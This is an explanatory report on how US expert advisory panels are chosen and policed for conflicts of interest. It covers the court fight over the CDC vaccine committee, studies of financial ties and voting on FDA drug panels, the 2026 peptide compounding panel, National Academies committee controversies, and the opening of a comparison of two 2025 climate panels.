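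The department that sponsors the committee also writes its charter, which defines the relevant expertise. The court considered a charter that the department had revised in December 2025, with a filing date of 1 April 2026, and Murphy found that it did not differ from the earlier version in any way that mattered to the case. A later revision was more important. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs, describes a charter of June 2026 that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and emphasised alternative ways to prevent disease. A department can more easily defend appointing people with no vaccine experience if part of the committee's job is to assess alternatives to vaccines. Federal rules also no longer require a balance plan, so a future court may have none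 to compare with the appointments.

### Protection that comes through the courts

The lawsuit restrained the sponsor, but the ruling came nine months after the first new appointments. In that time the committee met, voted and changed national vaccine policy. Murphy called it a close question whether the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm. If he had decided they did not, the thirteen members would have stayed in place until a full judgment.

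The ruling left the committee with two members, too few to hold a vote, and it has not functioned since. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported in October that the committee had cancelled two meetings and would probably have to cancel a third. As a result, according to McCrear and Goad (2026), in *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?*, the committee's recommendation was missing after the FDA's own vaccine panel chose the strain for the 2026–27 COVID-19 vaccines in May. That recommendation normally comes next. The FDA also approved a new flu vaccine that had done well in tests on older adults, but the CDC had by then stopped issuing recommendations, according to Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*.

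The government says it cannot rebuild the committee because the court might block any new members too. But Murphy had expressly declined to stop the department from appointing a lawful committee, and the government did not appeal until 29 April, about six weeks after the ruling. When it asked for a faster schedule in June, the medical groups called its urgency a "red herring" and accused the department of stalling for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Both accounts may be partly right. If the department feared another lawsuit, it could have run the old two-year search, or a shorter public one, and had a much stronger defence.

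Medical societies have tried to fill the gap with their own vaccine schedules. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, which is also a plaintiff, told a conference that this was "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", because the societies lack the resources to replace a working federal committee. Their schedules also lack the legal effect of the federal committee's. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published one in August 2025, Kennedy warned that doctors whose recommendations differed from the CDC's list would lose their legal protection against vaccine injury claims.

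The judge has also become part of the political dispute. President Biden appointed Murphy, and Turley (2026) pointed out in *Murphy's Law* that the Supreme Court had already rebuked him twice over immigration cases. People who distrust Kennedy's panel may welcome the ruling, but those who distrust Murphy may see it as a judge choosing the government's doctors.

The government appealed only the suspension of the thirteen appointments, so the votes and the January schedule stay blocked for now, however the appeal is decided. Three First Circuit judges heard the case on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order did not explain why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to tell what harm the block was meant to prevent. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, answered that the block protected public health. Barron's doubts concerned the remedy,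 so the appeals court could restore the members, or send the order back for a better explanation, without deciding whether the committee was fairly balanced. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no decision.

The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. The Infectious Diseases Society of America is still suing but has urged qualified experts to apply. Kennedy will make the final choice.

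## FDA drug panels and the votes of members with financial ties

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and often asks a panel of outside experts about difficult cases. Kennedy defended his dismissal of the vaccine committee partly by pointing to its members' income from drug companies. Researchers have used FDA panels to test whether such income changes votes, because the agency publishes transcripts that record members' votes and declared financial ties.

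### How the FDA fills a panel

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or painkillers. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency generally publishes a request for nominations in the Federal Register and then appoints the members itself, which is a form of sponsor appointment. The health secretary, the assistant secretary for health and the FDA commissioner may also appoint members. Members serve terms of up to four years, but the secretary or the commissioner can remove them sooner.

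The FDA can add temporary members to a panel for a single meeting. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) counted an average of 7.2 standing and 5.2 temporary members at 310 meetings about specific products in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, a report the FDA commissioned from the consultancy Eastern Research Group. The agency had therefore picked about two in five members at a typical meeting specifically for that meeting. This lets it bring in expertise the standing committee lacks, but also gives it a second chance to shape the panel once it knows which product is under review.

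Most members are academics and practising doctors. The law also requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has appointed patient representatives, who speak from the experience of patients or their carers. Both normally vote on drug matters. Although they are called representatives, the FDA appoints them as special government employees, so federal ethics rules cover them. The industry representative has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements.

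Before each meeting, panel members fill in a form listing investments, consulting work, grants and other interests connected with the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver by arguing that the stake is too small to matter or that the panel needs the person's expertise. The agency must publish each waiver and its reasons at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, it let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms judge a new injection for leg pain.

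If a member has a weaker tie, such as a close relationship with somebody involved in the case, the FDA can authorise the member to take part anyway, and it does not publish these authorisations. FDA officials told GAO that government ethics regulations generally prohibit the agency from publishing them. For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025, the agency sent 496 invitations. Its screening led to 15 exclusions, one waiver and seven of these authorisations.

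### The laws of 2007 and 2012

The pressure for stricter rules came partly from a 2005 meeting about three COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers with suspected heart risks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for the other members. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market, according to Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*.

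In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant each year and allowed them only where a committee needed essential expertise. The agency went further in 2008 with a step-by-step test that generally ruled out a waiver for anyone with more than $50,000 at stake.

Congress removed the cap in 2012 but ordered the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews members' finances. In 2019 the agency withdrew its 2008 test, intending to update it. By March 2026 it still had not published a replacement, although officials said they had drafted one. Waivers still stayed rare, with between zero and almost 4 per cent of meeting participants receiving one each year from 2015 to 2024. The agency seems to have kept its stricter practices without the cap, but outsiders can no longer read the test it applies.

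### Whether members with ties vote differently

Peter Lurie of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had campaigned for fuller disclosure, and his team read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a financial tie. The team then examined votes on one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings. After setting aside unanimous votes and meetings without ties, they found that members with any tie were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the tally less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have reversed any recommendation.

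The pattern behind the 10 per cent was odd, because members with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug, while members with ties to the drug maker itself appeared less likely to support it. Only 11 meetings were usable for the second comparison, however, and the difference could easily have been chance.

The FDA objected to Lurie's interpretation, arguing that a member who holds shares in a rival company should want the new drug to fail, and so votes against their own interest by voting for approval. The agency then paid for the Eastern Research Group study, which repeated Lurie's methods on 172 meetings held up to early 2008. Ackerley and colleagues found no evidence that financial ties made members more likely to vote in their own financial interest.

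Both sides may have been partly right. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, they had measured something closer to an opinion than a conflict of interest. An ethics officer could reasonably ignore a vote that went against a member's financial interest, but an official balancing a panel's views should want to know that people who work with the industry tend to approve its products.

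Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, found a clearer effect by separating members who had ties only to the drug maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The study analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. Members with ties to both the drug maker and its competitors showed no significant bias, with an odds ratio of 1.16.

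These ratios are easy to misread because odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. If a member without ties has, for example, a 60 per cent chance of voting for the drug, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 raises the chance to about 69 per cent, and multiplying them by 4.97 raises it to about 88 per cent. A different starting chance would give different results.

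An odds ratio also cannot show that the money caused the votes. Companies may invite experts who already think well of their drugs onto their advisory boards, and those experts might have voted the same way unpaid. The distinction matters less to someone choosing a panel than to a scientist, because a member with an 88 per cent chance of voting yes is a poor judge of the drug either way.

Several other studies found no effect. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) examined 5,719 votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. Experts with ties voted for approval 64.2 per cent of the time and experts without ties 62.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The institute, based at George Mason University, had senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline on its board of overseers, and Lurie's team came from an organisation with a position on the other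 side. Both teams published their methods, and Lurie's team shared its data with Eastern Research Group, which largely reproduced its results.

The institute's result also disagrees less with Pham-Kanter's than it seems to. In its figures for 2002 to 2012, 89.1 per cent of conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5 per cent involved the drug maker. The total exceeds 100 per cent because some members had both, which implies that more than half of the members with a tie to the drug maker also had one to a competitor. Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among members with both ties, so including them would hide a bias among members tied only to the drug maker.

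Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, found no link between financial ties and votes on the panel for stomach and bowel drugs. Only 33 of the 476 votes they studied came from members with ties to the drug maker. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.18 for those members, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 2.39, so the data fit both no effect and an effect as large as Pham-Kanter's. They also cite two larger studies that found no link, one of cancer panels from 2000 to 2014 and one of all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014. Those studies cover years when the 2007 law was already limiting waivers, and the stricter screening may have worked.

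Because the FDA had already excluded the members whose conflicts it considered most serious, all of this research covers only the members it let through. A finding of no effect may therefore mean that financial ties are harmless, or that the agency screened out the harmful ones.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. They found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who testify at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages speakers to declare their interests but does not require it. Lurie's team counted 47 instances in which a drug maker had flown a speaker in. Because nobody appoints these speakers, selecting committee members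 carefully does not address this route of influence.

The FDA chose the members of every panel in these studies, so the data can show whether members with financial ties vote differently from colleagues without them, but not whether panels chosen by sitting members or outside nominators would have given different advice.

### The patient and consumer seats

Seats for patients and consumers are meant to bring in people from outside the medical profession and the drug industry. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked up the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active, and the groups' donors, for 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, at least one was active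 in a group funded by the maker of the drug under review.

The shares were higher on some committees, such as the nervous system panel, where the consumer representative had a tie to an industry-funded group at 89 per cent of meetings. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed a group had no drug company donors when they could not find a list of its donors.

The section of the FDA's form where a representative might report such ties, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of it. The section's instructions mention research materials and researcher-initiated studies but not charities. If the agency learns of the tie, it may treat it as a question of appearances and authorise the member to take part, and the public never sees the authorisation.

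Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the funding changed votes. In the Searle study, patient representatives with declared ties voted for approval 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for those without ties. This hints at an effect, but the group was small and the gap could be chance. After adjusting for other factors, the institute also found that patient representatives were 34 per cent more likely than experts to vote for a drug, and consumer representatives 22 per cent less likely. An agency that wants a particular result could therefore make that result more likely by deciding how many seats of each type to create, without choosing anybody with a conflict of interest.

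### What strict rules cost

The FDA and the drug companies want the same scientists. The Searle report argues that if financial ties do not change votes, rules against them only shrink the pool of experts. It cites the director of the FDA's drug centre, who said the restrictions after 2007 had made it hard to fill vacancies with people experienced in highly technical fields. It also cites a coalition of 80 patient groups that asked Congress to loosen the restrictions.

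Excluding members with conflicts of interest can leave a panel without expertise it needs. The panel that discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The FDA might have filled the gap with a temporary member if it had found one in time.

The shortage of experts without financial ties varies by field and may partly reflect how hard the agency looks for them. In Lurie's data, members had ties in 20 per cent or less of attendances on seven of the 16 committees, but in 51 per cent on the anaesthetics committee. Between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the cancer panel needed 24 conflict-of-interest waivers, the most of any of the drug centre's committees, and nine of those committees needed none.

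None of these studies measured whether panels with stricter rules gave worse advice. The Searle institute planned a second phase that would come closer to measuring this by comparing votes with a benchmark of correct decisions. Until someone does this well, the case for expertise rests on testimony and examples like the missing cardiologist.

The evidence supports a rule narrower than a ban on all ties. Pham-Kanter found bias among members tied only to the drug maker, most strongly among its advisers. Of the 950 declared ties in the Eastern Research Group sample, 695 were to competitors and only 212 to the drug maker. A panel could exclude everyone who works exclusively with the company under review and still keep most of the experts it might lose under a full ban. An AI panel would then treat someone who advises only the company whose model is under review as a greater concern than someone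 who consults for several of its rivals.

### Whether the agency asks at all

The FDA chooses the members of its drug panels and also decides whether the panels meet. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 409 drug panel meetings between 2010 and 2021. The annual number fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Earlier work they cite found that panels reviewed more than half of newly approved drugs in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021.

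The FDA's decisions matched the panel's vote 88 per cent of the time. This could mean that the votes influenced the agency, but members may have guessed what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may have arranged the panel to favour the decision it wanted. The FDA also writes the questions, and their wording varies considerably. In a few cases it asked members whether it should delay approval until a trial had finished, instead of whether it should approve the drug.

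When the FDA and its panels disagreed, the FDA was usually the more willing to approve. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that panels had supported and 20 of the 60 they had opposed. Many of those 20 approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence in the drug's favour, but only eight drugs in the 12 years went back to a panel for a second vote. Panels had rejected six of the eight the first time. They supported all eight the second time, and the FDA then approved them all.

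The COVID-19 vaccines are a clearer example of the agency avoiding an unwelcome answer. Its vaccine panel declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised one without reconvening the panel. Daval and colleagues offer ordinary reasons for the general decline in meetings, including the time and cost of preparing them and disruption from the pandemic. Still, an agency that can choose not to convene a panel has less need to control who sits on it.

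In 2025 the FDA, then under Commissioner Marty Makary, began using what it called expert panels. Agency officials told GAO that these are not advisory committees and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to them. In November, when the agency asked companies to remove the most prominent warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, Makary said the change was "based on" one such panel. In 2026 RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the 2023 study, had questioned whether the practice is lawful.

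Makary has since left. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, decided to restore the routine use of advisory committees and to consult them on some of Makary's disputed decisions, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026).

### New rules and new members in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit appointments to its advisory committees of people employed by companies it regulates. It made exceptions for seats that a statute requires and for expertise that only a company employee has, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA moves to block biopharma employees from serving on advisory committees*. Kanter, who had published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter, did not expect much to change. She told BioSpace, for *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, that industry representatives already had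 no vote and that the harder problem was the industry ties of the scientists who could vote.

A year later the department gave votes to people who sold the kind of product they would be judging. The FDA's panel on pharmacy compounding advises on which ingredients pharmacists may use when they mix medicines to order. In July 2026 it was due to consider seven peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Clinics and websites sell them for healing injuries, building muscle and looking younger, though there is little evidence that they work. Kennedy has called himself a "big fan" of peptides.

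Earlier versions of the panel consisted mostly of university experts and had rejected a series of peptides as too risky. By the time of the meeting, eight of the 14 members were recent appointees under Kennedy, according to *The (Pep)Tides Turn*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. ABC News reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) that more than half a dozen panellists ran clinics, pharmacies or online businesses that specialised in peptides. One of them, Gabriel Alizaidy, charged $500 for a consultation that included advice on where to buy peptides. The FDA's roster lists his expertise as clinical research and his term as ending in May 2030. In the week before the meeting, FDA staff raised concerns internally about members' conflicts of interest, according to Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026).

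FDA scientists recommended against all seven peptides, and the panel backed six. It backed three by 8 to 6 with one abstention, and AJMC's *FDA Panel Backs 6 Peptides for Compounding* (2026) describes similarly narrow margins for the others. Observers could recall few if any cases of this panel going against the staff's written advice. Fortune (2026) attributed the result to the panel's unusual make-up. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* that one supporter, the pharmacist David Pope, said doctors and pharmacists should judge the risk for each patient, while several of those who voted no on individual peptides cited missing safety data.

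The margins were narrow enough that the new members could have decided the outcome. Their motives are harder to determine. They had money at stake, many had probably believed in peptides before they sold them, and an administration that wanted looser rules had appointed them. The voting studies can't separate these influences, because they cover panels that the FDA filled mainly with academics and screened for conflicts. Comparing members with and without financial ties would also miss much of the problem here, since an official who wants a yes vote can appoint enthusiasts who own no peptide business.

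The vote does not bind the FDA. Before pharmacists could legally use the six peptides, the agency would have to accept the advice, propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version.

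## How the US National Academies pick their committees

The US National Academies are a private, non-profit institution that has advised the government on science since 1863, and they pick their own committees. A health secretary who wants a friendlier government vaccine committee can appoint one, but cannot choose who writes a vaccine report that the secretary pays the Academies to produce.

### Elected members and appointed committees

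There are three National Academies, for science, engineering and medicine. The existing members of each academy elect new ones for outstanding contributions to their field.

For each study, staff at the National Academies assemble a new committee of unpaid experts from inside and outside the academies. Election to an academy does not put a scientist on a committee. About 6,000 people a year volunteer for the institution's projects, according to its *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. Under its *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the chair of the National Research Council, the institution's operating arm, has final authority over appointments. The president of the National Academy of Sciences holds that post. The academy's members elect the president, so they have some influence over study committees, although they do not vote on them.

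The Academies' staff and standing boards agree on a statement of task with the sponsor, and the executive committee of the governing board must approve it. According to the National Academy of Engineering, this review often changes the task, and the Academies occasionally turn down a study that they consider badly framed. The sponsor may suggest candidates for the committee, but its own employees cannot normally serve, and it cannot propose changes to the report. Once a project is under way, all sponsors must agree to any substantive change in it.

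The Academies also depend on sponsors' money. Government agencies supplied more than 80 per cent of their budget in 2004, according to *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), a report by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group. When the National Academies (2025) announced a restructuring amid changes in federal budgets, an executive said it would help them adapt more quickly to sponsors' needs. An agency that dislikes the Academies' reports cannot dismiss a committee, but it can stop ordering studies. The Academies can pay for a study themselves, as they did in 2025 for a climate study that led to congressional inquiries, but they have limited money for this.

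### The law of 1997

Congress left the Academies out of the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, but in January 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act applied to them. Animal rights groups had sued because they could not attend the deliberations of a committee writing a guide to the care of laboratory animals. The Academies protested that the Act would take away their independence. They had reason to worry, because its ordinary rules give a federal officer considerable control over meetings. That December, Congress added a section to the Act with separate rules for the Academies.

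The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars a federal agency from using the advice of an Academies committee that it commissioned if any federal officer managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must also make their best efforts to ensure that no member has a relevant conflict of interest, that the membership is fairly balanced for the committee's functions, and that the final report is the result of the Academies' independent judgement. A conflict of interest is allowed only if the Academies decide that it is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public.

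The law largely lets the Academies decide whether they have met these requirements. It requires a committee to be balanced "as determined by the Academy", so neither the sponsor nor anyone else outside the institution controls that balance.

### Choosing the committee on engineered crops

In 2014 the Academies formed a committee to review the record of genetically engineered crops, including the evidence for alleged harms such as damage to health, herbicide-resistant weeds and poor yields. Foundations and the Department of Agriculture paid for the study, and the National Academies published the committee's report, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016.

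Staff begin by identifying the disciplines that the task requires. The 2003 policy then in force also told them to consider differences of opinion within a discipline. For some studies, it recommended including people with direct experience of an industry or environmental work, although nobody sits on a committee as a representative. Interest groups and members of the public could suggest names.

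Each candidate fills in a confidential form about jobs, consulting, investments, patents, research funding and public statements on the study's subject. The head of an agency paying for the study can ask in writing to see the information on conflicts of interest. If the chair of the National Research Council agrees, the sponsor sees information about members that is not public.

Whether a tie counts as a conflict of interest depends largely on the committee's task. Under the 2003 policy, an employee of an aerospace company could normally join a broad study of new space missions, because the study would not directly affect a particular financial interest. If a committee had to choose which of two telescopes to fund, the Academies would need to examine its members' employers much more closely. So a sponsor who asks for a broad study also widens the pool of people eligible to write it.

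Once staff have a list, the Academies publish the names and short biographies as provisional appointments and accept public comments for 20 calendar days. In a closed session at the first meeting, the members discuss their own views, possible conflicts of interest and any missing expertise.

The crops committee changed at this stage. Two members resigned around the time of the first meeting, and the public had sent comments on the list. The Academies added one person with experience in molecular biology and two with expertise in sociology and international experience. The final committee had 20 members, which is large for an Academies committee. The report stated that the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members.

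### Six members with ties to industry

Sheldon Krimsky, a professor at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab, a researcher at the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, checked that statement in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017). They searched patent records, CVs, news articles and the disclosures in members' own papers for 2012 to 2016, and found that six of the 20 members had financial ties to the subject that the report did not disclose. Five had research funding from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four had both. All the ties were to interests that stood to gain from genetic engineering.

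The Academies objected that Krimsky and Schwab had used stricter rules than theirs. The two researchers counted investments of any size and some past ties, while the Academies ignored investments under $10,000 and generally looked only at current ties. But these differences explain little of the result, because five of the six members had patents or company funding during the study. A better objection is that some ties were weak. Universities or research foundations owned most of the patents the paper lists, although inventors often share the royalties. The evidence of one member's tie was a line in a 2012 paper acknowledging support from the Scotts Company, a lawn products firm. Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether any tie had changed the report's conclusions.

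More seriously, a letter had warned the Academies about two of the six members, documenting their patents and research funding. The public could not find out how the Academies dealt with it, because the Academies do not release comments on a committee's membership.

The Academies had also accepted between $1 million and $5 million each from the crop biotechnology companies Monsanto, DuPont and Dow. The report listed the study's own funders but not this money. It did disclose that someone from Monsanto sat on the board that helped oversee the study. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers such boards, warns that other members may defer too much to a colleague whose employer sponsors the Academies' work.

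In a statement, the National Academies (2017) called it "unfair and disingenuous" to replace their policy with the two authors' definition of a conflict of interest. They pointed out that they had posted the funding sources of hundreds of the report's references online and that outside experts had reviewed the report anonymously.

Within weeks the Academies had agreed to review the policy. James Hinchman, a senior official, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that it might be time for an update. He also said that the Academies had used about 5,500 experts in 2016 and found a relevant conflict in 14 of them, or about one in 400. That rate is so low that it probably reflects a narrow definition of conflict more than a lack of conflicts among the experts.

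The Academies immediately began printing members' conflicts of interest in the reports, instead of only listing them online, and applied the same rules to their own staff. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, they were also considering a new dollar threshold and whether to count past ties.

### The drug committee and the 2021 policy

The Academies took four more years to change the definition of a conflict of interest, and by then they faced another controversy. In February 2021 an Academies committee advised Congress on expensive drugs that companies sell in vials larger than most patients need. Patients and insurers pay for the medicine that doctors throw away. The committee recommended against making the companies refund the money.

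In *At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy* (2021), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported that at least seven of the committee's 14 members had past or current ties to drug companies that the committee's report had not mentioned. One of the seven, the Harvard health economist Anupam Jena, was working as an expert witness for the drug company Merck at $875 an hour while serving on the committee. The committee's report had disclosed conflicts for two other members, which the Academies considered unavoidable.

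The members' answers suggest that the rules were more at fault than the people. Jena said he had disclosed all his financial relationships to the Academies before they appointed him. Ya-Chen Tina Shih, another member, had done paid work for AstraZeneca ten days before the Academies asked whether she was interested in serving, so the work counted as a past interest. She agreed that an ongoing relationship should have disqualified her. William Kearney, the Academies' spokesman, said the committee was appropriately balanced and that the Academies had found no other current conflicts when it convened.

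POGO also noticed a tension in Jena's arguments. At a webinar about the report, Jena predicted that if the government paid for only half of each vial, companies would double the price. In the Merck case, Jena had argued that the company would lose many customers if it raised the price of a cholesterol drug. Both claims could be true, because the cholesterol drug had substitutes and some cancer drugs may not. The Senate voted for refunds anyway, days after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar proposal would save $3.2 billion over nine years. POGO disclosed that it had itself received grants for other work from Arnold Ventures, which supports cheaper prescription drugs.

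In September 2021, after Kaiser Health News reported on two committee members, the Academies adopted a new policy. Members had to disclose relevant relationships from the previous five years, and the Academies had to publish them in their reports, but only current interests could disqualify a member. The policy also exempted financial assets worth less than $15,000 and merit-based research grants that left the researcher free to conduct and publish the work.

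POGO considered this inadequate and sent the Academies 11 recommendations that December. It wanted them to disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, or with relevant shares of any value, unless the Academies published a reason for an exception. It also asked the Academies to publish nominees' ties at the start of the 20-day comment period, list their own income from affected companies in each report, and require outside speakers to declare their interests. Members who worked through consulting firms would have had to name the clients they worked for.

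The disclosure recommendations would exclude hardly anyone and would make the comment period more useful, because the public cannot object to a tie that a short biography leaves out. The ten-year bar is harder to defend because it could have removed most of the drug committee, and the FDA voting studies better support a narrower bar on people who work only for the company under review.

### The primate committee

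In 2022 the Academies formed a committee to assess the need for monkeys and other primates in research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and how far methods without animals could replace them. In *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute counted 13 provisional members, of whom 10 had used animals in research. Only three knew the non-animal methods well, two of whom also used animals. PETA, an animal rights group, worked from a list of 15 names and found that 10 had published experiments on monkeys and eight had received NIH funding.

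The Animal Welfare Institute objected most to which members the Academies had flagged for possible conflicts of interest. The Academies flagged two members, both for links to companies that produce non-animal methods, but none of the members who made a living from primate research. The final report, *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023), disclosed three unavoidable conflicts, again all involving people with a job or financial interest in companies developing alternatives to animals.

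The Academies said they needed these three people's expertise and could find nobody equivalent without a conflict. They added that a finding of conflict is not a judgement of anyone's behaviour. All three kept their seats, so the committee kept their expertise, but the label gave readers reason to be wary of only one side.

The rules probably caused this asymmetry without anybody intending it. A founder of a company that makes artificial organs for drug tests owns something whose value the report could change. A scientist who has spent 30 years working with monkeys on NIH grants may have more to lose, but the Academies' policy exempts grants awarded on merit. Some members on the animal side also had ties to companies. According to the National Academies' biographies of the members, a primate centre scientist had research funding from three drug and vaccine companies, and another member had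 company funding for work on primates.

The committee concluded in May 2023 that the country's dependence on imported monkeys was undermining its readiness for health emergencies. It also called for more work to develop alternatives, according to Fortune's *Solving ‘the next public health crisis’ is being undermined by a shortage* (2023). A committee with fewer animal researchers might have reached the same view, since imports of one widely used species had fallen by 20 per cent after China stopped shipping it, but it would have convinced the critics more easily.

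### A count of 21 committees

In a broader 2006 study, Goozner and Maudlin examined 320 members of 21 Academies committees. At least 56 of them, or 18 per cent, had a financial tie within the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in the topic. Goozner and Maudlin classed 66 members as pro-industry and found only nine who worked for or were close to environmental or public interest groups. About half the committees had members with identifiable biases but nobody with an opposing view to balance them.

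The way members were classified makes some imbalance likely. A long financial relationship with a company could get a member counted as pro-industry, while a toxicologist who favoured strict pollution limits counted on the other side only if closely identified with a campaigning group. Still, a difference of 66 to nine is too large to come from classification alone.

Kearney told Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, that the five-year definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. If an old tie revealed a bias, Kearney said, the Academies could add somebody with the opposite view. Goozner accepted that the study found no evidence that industry ties distorted the Academies' conclusions, but wondered whether those ties made committees less bold. This would be hard to test, because Academies committees, unlike FDA panels, deliberate in private and usually publish a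 consensus.

### Whether a field can judge itself

The argument for the Academies' method is that experts are best able to recognise other experts, and the record supports this on competence. Critics of the crops, drug and primate committees mostly complained about money and balance. They seldom claimed that a member was unqualified, which was the ground on which the judge ruled against Kennedy's vaccine committee. Specialists can also spot gaps that an official might miss, such as a shortage of molecular biologists on a crops panel. Outside reviewers also check the committees' reports. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who reviewed the crops report, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the Academies "review things all but to death".

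But choosing a committee also involves deciding which fields should have seats, and researchers tend to think their own field deserves most of them. Primate researchers can judge better than anyone whether a colleague runs a good primate laboratory, but they are much less suited to deciding whether the country needs such laboratories, because a negative answer would threaten their own work. They may not recognise this as bias if everyone they respect shares their view. PETA complained that nobody on the committee was an expert on primates' natural behaviour or on the effects of taking them from the wild. Goozner and Maudlin thought the Academies relied too much on existing boards and routine contacts, and proposed a public call for nominations at least three months before a committee first meets.

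The closed discussion at the first meeting is a weak safeguard against this. Krimsky and Schwab doubted that professional colleagues would openly judge one another's fitness to serve, and Goozner and Maudlin pointed out that some members may barely know each other by then.

The objection matters most when a committee must decide whether a field's work is safe or necessary, and much less when it must answer a technical question whose answer would not harm the field. Even in the first case, the objection does not show that the sponsor should choose the members, since the sponsor may have a stake as well. The Academies could keep choosing the experts and let people outside the field check the members' finances and the committee's balance. In 2009 the Academies' National Academy of Medicine recommended something similar to medical institutions. It advised them to create special conflict-of-interest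 committees and noted that including members of the public on such panels generally improves accountability. In 2017 Krimsky and Schwab found no sign that the Academies had such a committee themselves.

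## Two climate panels of 2025, chosen in different ways

In the summer of 2025 two American panels, one chosen by a cabinet secretary and the other by the National Academies, reviewed whether greenhouse gases do harm. Both addressed the EPA's upcoming decision on whether to rescind its 2009 "endangerment finding". That finding held that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and the agency's limits on vehicle emissions rested on it. On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding, and it took public comments until 22 September.

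### Five members chosen by the energy secretary

*Order* (Young, 2025), a judge's interim ruling in a lawsuit over the Climate Working Group, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally invited the group's members. Wright picked four scientists and an economist. All five had expressed scepticism about leading assessments of the impact of climate change, according to *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025). The Energy Department formed the group in March 2025, and the members submitted a draft by 27 May. Outsiders could not comment on the choice of members, because the department did not disclose the group until months after it began work, according to the complaint filed by the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), the advocacy group that brought the lawsuit.

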